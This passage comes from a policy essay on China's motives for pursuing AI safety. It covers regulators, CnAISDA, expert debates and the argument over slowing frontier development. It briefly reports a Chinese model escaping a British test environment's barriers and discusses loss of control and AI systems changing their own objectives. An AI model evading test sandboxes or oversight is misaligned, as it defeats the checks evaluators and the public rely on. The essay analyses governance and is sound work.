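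These explanations lead to different expectations. If scientists persuaded China's leaders, the government would introduce binding tests for dangerous abilities. If the aim was diplomatic, most of the activity would be abroad. If safety mainly means political security, regulators would mostly test what chatbots say.

### Scientists persuaded some of the leaders

Sheehan argued in August 2024 that persuasion explained the shift. He wrote that concern grew first among elite scientists and then seemed to be "gaining some traction in the country's top policy circles". Xi Jinping's call for human control of AI and the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety oversight came after warnings from respected scientists such as Andrew Yao.

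Sheehan acknowledged a weakness in this account. Asked how well the party's leaders understood AI, he told Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* that "we don't really know". He could only infer that Yao's message had reached them, partly from a letter in which Xi congratulated Yao on 20 years of work in China. The letter shows that Xi respects Yao, but it doesn't establish that he has read Yao's warnings.

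Sheehan also named signs to watch for. One was regulators requiring developers to test for certain extreme risks, using methods from Chinese laboratories. An even stronger sign would be a Chinese institution like the British and American AI safety institutes. China has since founded CnAISDA, but it does not test models. As of late 2026, there was still no public evidence of a compulsory test for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

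The nearest thing to one is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. But a developer could make these improvements and still be unable to stop an agent reliably.

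Slow progress doesn't prove that the leaders were unconvinced, since Chinese regulators took about four years to turn worries about news algorithms into a binding regulation. But they issued final rules on chatbots less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, and almost two and a half years have passed since the Third Plenum, so the leaders have evidently not treated runaway AI as an emergency. At most, the scientists seem to have persuaded some of them that it is worth preparing for.

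There are signs of that preparation. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing's latest safety framework includes a warning that AI may show "a self-accelerating trend". Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues had described much the same danger, an AI that redesigns itself, in 2021. The drafters could have found the idea in foreign work instead, but it now appears in an official framework as well as in scientists' papers.

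### China wanted a seat at the table

Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the government's support for CnAISDA probably came mainly from "aspirations for global participation". They called the association a "passport" to conversations about what could be the most important technology of the century. But they credited the experts themselves with "authentic concern".

Sheehan had considered a similar motive for China's attendance at the Bletchley summit. Chinese officials had often said they feared exclusion from international rule-making. He could not tell whether they were showing real concern or "geopolitical maneuvering".

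CnAISDA fits this explanation well. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

China remained interested in AI safety after the change of government in Washington, which is some evidence that it had not taken up the subject mainly to join a conversation that Americans were leading. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States later removed "safety" from its institute's name. Xi still spoke of unprecedented risks in April 2025, and TC260 expanded its safety framework that September.

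The test isn't conclusive. Singer and colleagues point out that the American retreat left a gap in international leadership that China could partly fill, which could explain more speeches and conferences. But it doesn't explain well the advice to Chinese developers to keep weapons material out of their training data, because China could have filled the gap without giving that advice.

### Safety mainly means political security

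Alex Colville of China Media Project interviewed Sheehan in 2024 and published a direct challenge to his view in July 2025. Colville agreed that it made sense to look for common ground on catastrophic risks, but he argued that foreigners were imagining a convergence and that China's first priority was "control for political ends".

Colville's main evidence is the AI safety standards that took effect in November 2025. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. He also examined sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write. In these, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism".

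He then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and said that the government was working hard to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested a few and also praised official efforts.

Ten of the 17 companies that signed the AIIA safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards. Colville concludes that the standards probably show what the companies meant by "safety" in the pledge. This goes a little too far, because any company that sells a chatbot in China has a commercial reason to help write the rules it must follow, whatever its other concerns. The chatbots' answers likewise show that developers obey the censors, but not whether they also test for weapons knowledge.

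Colville's view, however, has been a better guide to binding rules than the other two. Even Sheehan learned at WAIC in 2024 that the CAC was much more hands-on than he had expected. Entrepreneurs told him that officials were constantly testing models and changing what counted as unacceptable content from week to week.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, added support for this view in a September 2026 essay for a magazine linked to the CAC. He named six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) recounts his fears that hostile forces would use fake videos and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. SCSP, an American think tank concerned with strategic competition, asks whose control Xi means by "human control".

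But Chen also warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could threaten China's critical infrastructure. That is a fear of catastrophic misuse, although the suspected culprit is foreign. The 2025 version of TC260's framework is even harder to explain by politics alone. It added the principle of "preventing loss of control", which an expert described on the CAC's website as a safeguard against threats to human survival. China's content regulation isn't all political either. AI companies must keep users from becoming dependent on their AI companions, The New York Times reports. Still, the compulsory tests for models mostly assess the content they produce rather than their capabilities.

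### Why several motives can be at work

These explanations can all be true, because different people and institutions in China can have different motives. Yao may fear extinction, while a diplomat wants influence, a censor wants chatbots that follow censorship rules and a company wants its licence.

SCSP roughly divides the bureaucracy by priority. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC care most about control, while the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry care most about speed, especially how fast people adopt AI. The government wants the use of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. People who work on frontier risk have much less authority than either camp. These groups overlap, since TC260 and CAICT, which belong to different camps, have both worked on extreme risks.

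If officials first supported Yao and Xue Lan because they were useful abroad, that support also put the two men in a better position to warn officials at home, even if the officials didn't share their reasons. Singer and colleagues thought Xi's April 2025 speech might already show the group's influence.

Some measures suit nearly everyone, so they reveal little about why officials adopted them. A reliable way to stop an AI agent, for example, would please a scientist who fears losing control, a censor who wants to shut down a service quickly and a bank that has to trust the software. Cases where these aims conflict are more informative. Powerful open models help China spread its technology, but nobody can withdraw them once they are released. So far, the state has mostly chosen to spread them.

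Officials' motives also matter more in China than in the United States, because fewer people outside the state can compel the government to act. Lawfare points out that courts, journalists and campaign groups all influence American AI policy. In China, the state suppresses dissent and company leaders mostly keep quiet about how AI will change society.

### ChatGPT, the summits and China's own progress

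ChatGPT best explains when the public debate began. Yao had mentioned AI safety in talks since about 2020, but according to Sheehan he did so more often and more urgently in 2023. BAAI held its day of talks on the subject that June, five months before the Bletchley summit. Xi's call for human control came two weeks before the summit, although Chinese officials may have timed it with the summit in mind.

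The foreign summits had more influence on the form that Chinese activity took, since CnAISDA and the AIIA pledge both had foreign models.

China's own progress came too late to explain the events of 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many people that China had reached the frontier, in January 2025, six months after the Third Plenum. That progress may help to explain what happened next. Singer and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders would worry more about a dangerous model from a Chinese laboratory than about a foreign one that most citizens cannot use. There was a real example of such a danger in August 2026, when a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot got around the barriers of a British government test environment.

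Singer and Sheehan offer a broader theory of timing. They see a cycle in Chinese AI policy in which leaders loosen rules to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. If frontier safety followed the same pattern, it would gain attention when leaders feel secure and lose it when they feel behind. The table compares Singer and Sheehan's four periods with the record on frontier safety.

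| Period | China's position, as leaders saw it | General AI controls | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Few | Hardly mentioned |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up; economy grew 8.4% in 2021 | Binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes | One line in the 2021 Ethical Norms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer final rules on chatbots | Scientists' warnings, Bletchley, Third Plenum, first TC260 framework |
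| Since early 2025 | At the frontier, with a weak economy | Labelling rules; closer supervision of DeepSeek | Xi's warnings, expanded frameworks, working group on standards |

The theory explains general controls well but frontier safety poorly. Attention to extreme risks grew from almost nothing when leaders felt most behind. American chip restrictions had just begun, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023.

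Attention increased again after DeepSeek's success, as the theory would suggest. But confidence also led to controls unrelated to preventing a catastrophe. Provincial officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets.

Four periods are a small sample, and analysts infer the leaders' mood partly from the policies that the mood is supposed to explain. Still, the record suggests a modified version of the theory, in which leaders pay attention to extreme risks when models become more capable, whoever builds them, but their willingness to make Chinese companies bear costs depends more on how secure they feel. Between 2022 and 2025 they could accept warnings and voluntary frameworks, which cost developers little. Whether a confident government with a strong economy would go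 further is unknown, because China has not had both confidence and a strong economy since ChatGPT appeared.

### How observers judged China in 2026

The most favourable assessments in 2026 relied heavily on statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements, from Xi's remarks on loss of control to an April 2026 discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders, in which Zeng Yi said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence from bringing catastrophic risk. MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has good reason to look for willing partners in China. Its collection supports the view that China would talk, which is all MIRI set out to show, but contains no Chinese rule that obliges a developer to do anything.

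The Straits Times used stronger evidence because it included regulators' documents as well as speeches. It concluded that the authorities considered AI's escape from human oversight "serious enough to plan for". It also noted that China's standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but that China, unlike Anthropic, had not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) disagreed in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to AI safety at the conference "groundbreaking" and reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". Triolo thinks the debate over whether China needs dedicated safety institutions is largely settled, and that the country now has a network of them. Shanghai AI Lab builds tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing work out which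 risks to test for.

Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference and heard a different account. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They paid little attention to weapons, and the companies' labs mostly did not treat loss of control as a priority. Developers treated safety as compliance. Several blamed American chip restrictions for leaving them too little computing power to test their models properly. Testing does use computing power, but these companies also have other reasons to want the chips.

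The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo was mostly describing research institutions and Graylin was mostly describing regulators and companies. Triolo also found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before its release, or that a bad result would automatically affect the regulator's decision. Both men therefore saw a gap between the people who study extreme risks and the people with power over developers, but they differ over how much the research matters while that gap remains.

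Some companies may also be doing more than they disclose. SCSP mentions a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on leading laboratories to slow development of more capable models and, in the same essay, asked for tighter limits on China's access to chips. China's foreign ministry called this "fearmongering". Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, presented this response alongside Chen's essay on AI risks, which had appeared that weekend. Someone who read only the ministry's response could easily conclude that China had lost interest in safety.

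*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang 2026), which Sheehan co-wrote, argues against that conclusion. Official criticism was mostly about how Amodei had described China, not about slowing down. Earlier in the summer, the head of OpenAI, several Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media covered those statements, but the government did not attack them. This comparison supports Zhuang's reading, although the government's silence is little evidence that it favors a slowdown.

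Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection among Chinese specialists. Many doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan would not work. In private, some influential advisers said they were increasingly worried and were interested in slowing down as one possible policy.

*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, accuses the American companies of trying to keep their market dominance and points out that they were still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares. The accusation closely resembles the one that Western analysts make about CnAISDA. The companies and CnAISDA both have something to gain from talking about safety, which is a reason to check their claims but does not show that they are false.

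The Chinese scholar Dong (2025) had already made a subtler version of this argument in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* Dong contends that international warnings fail to produce cooperation because defining AI risk has itself become a contest. In Dong's account, Americans emphasise existential risk from frontier models, which makes American companies look indispensable. Europeans emphasise ethics, where they have experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. The Tsinghua centre led by Fu Ying, CnAISDA's best-known advocate, republished the article, so the criticism comes from within the Chinese safety community.

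Dong is right that nobody chooses a list of AI risks from a neutral position, and usefully applies the point to China too. But the argument is weaker for dangers that people can measure. For example, the results of CAICT's tests for working attack code did not depend on which country had put cyberattacks on the list. Dong accepts that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential, and proposes that countries try different systems of governance and learn from one another.

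The disagreement among Chinese experts became more public on 2 December 2026, at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen said there that "development is paramount," according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. He and his colleagues had described a similar danger in 2021, so he had not abandoned the concern, but he did not want it to slow down anything else.

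Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and freedom to innovate. That comparison is demanding, since a regulator must certify an airliner before it may carry passengers.

Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If he is right, Gao's rule would be very hard to apply, because regulators might not discover that a system belonged in the restricted group until after it had changed its objectives.
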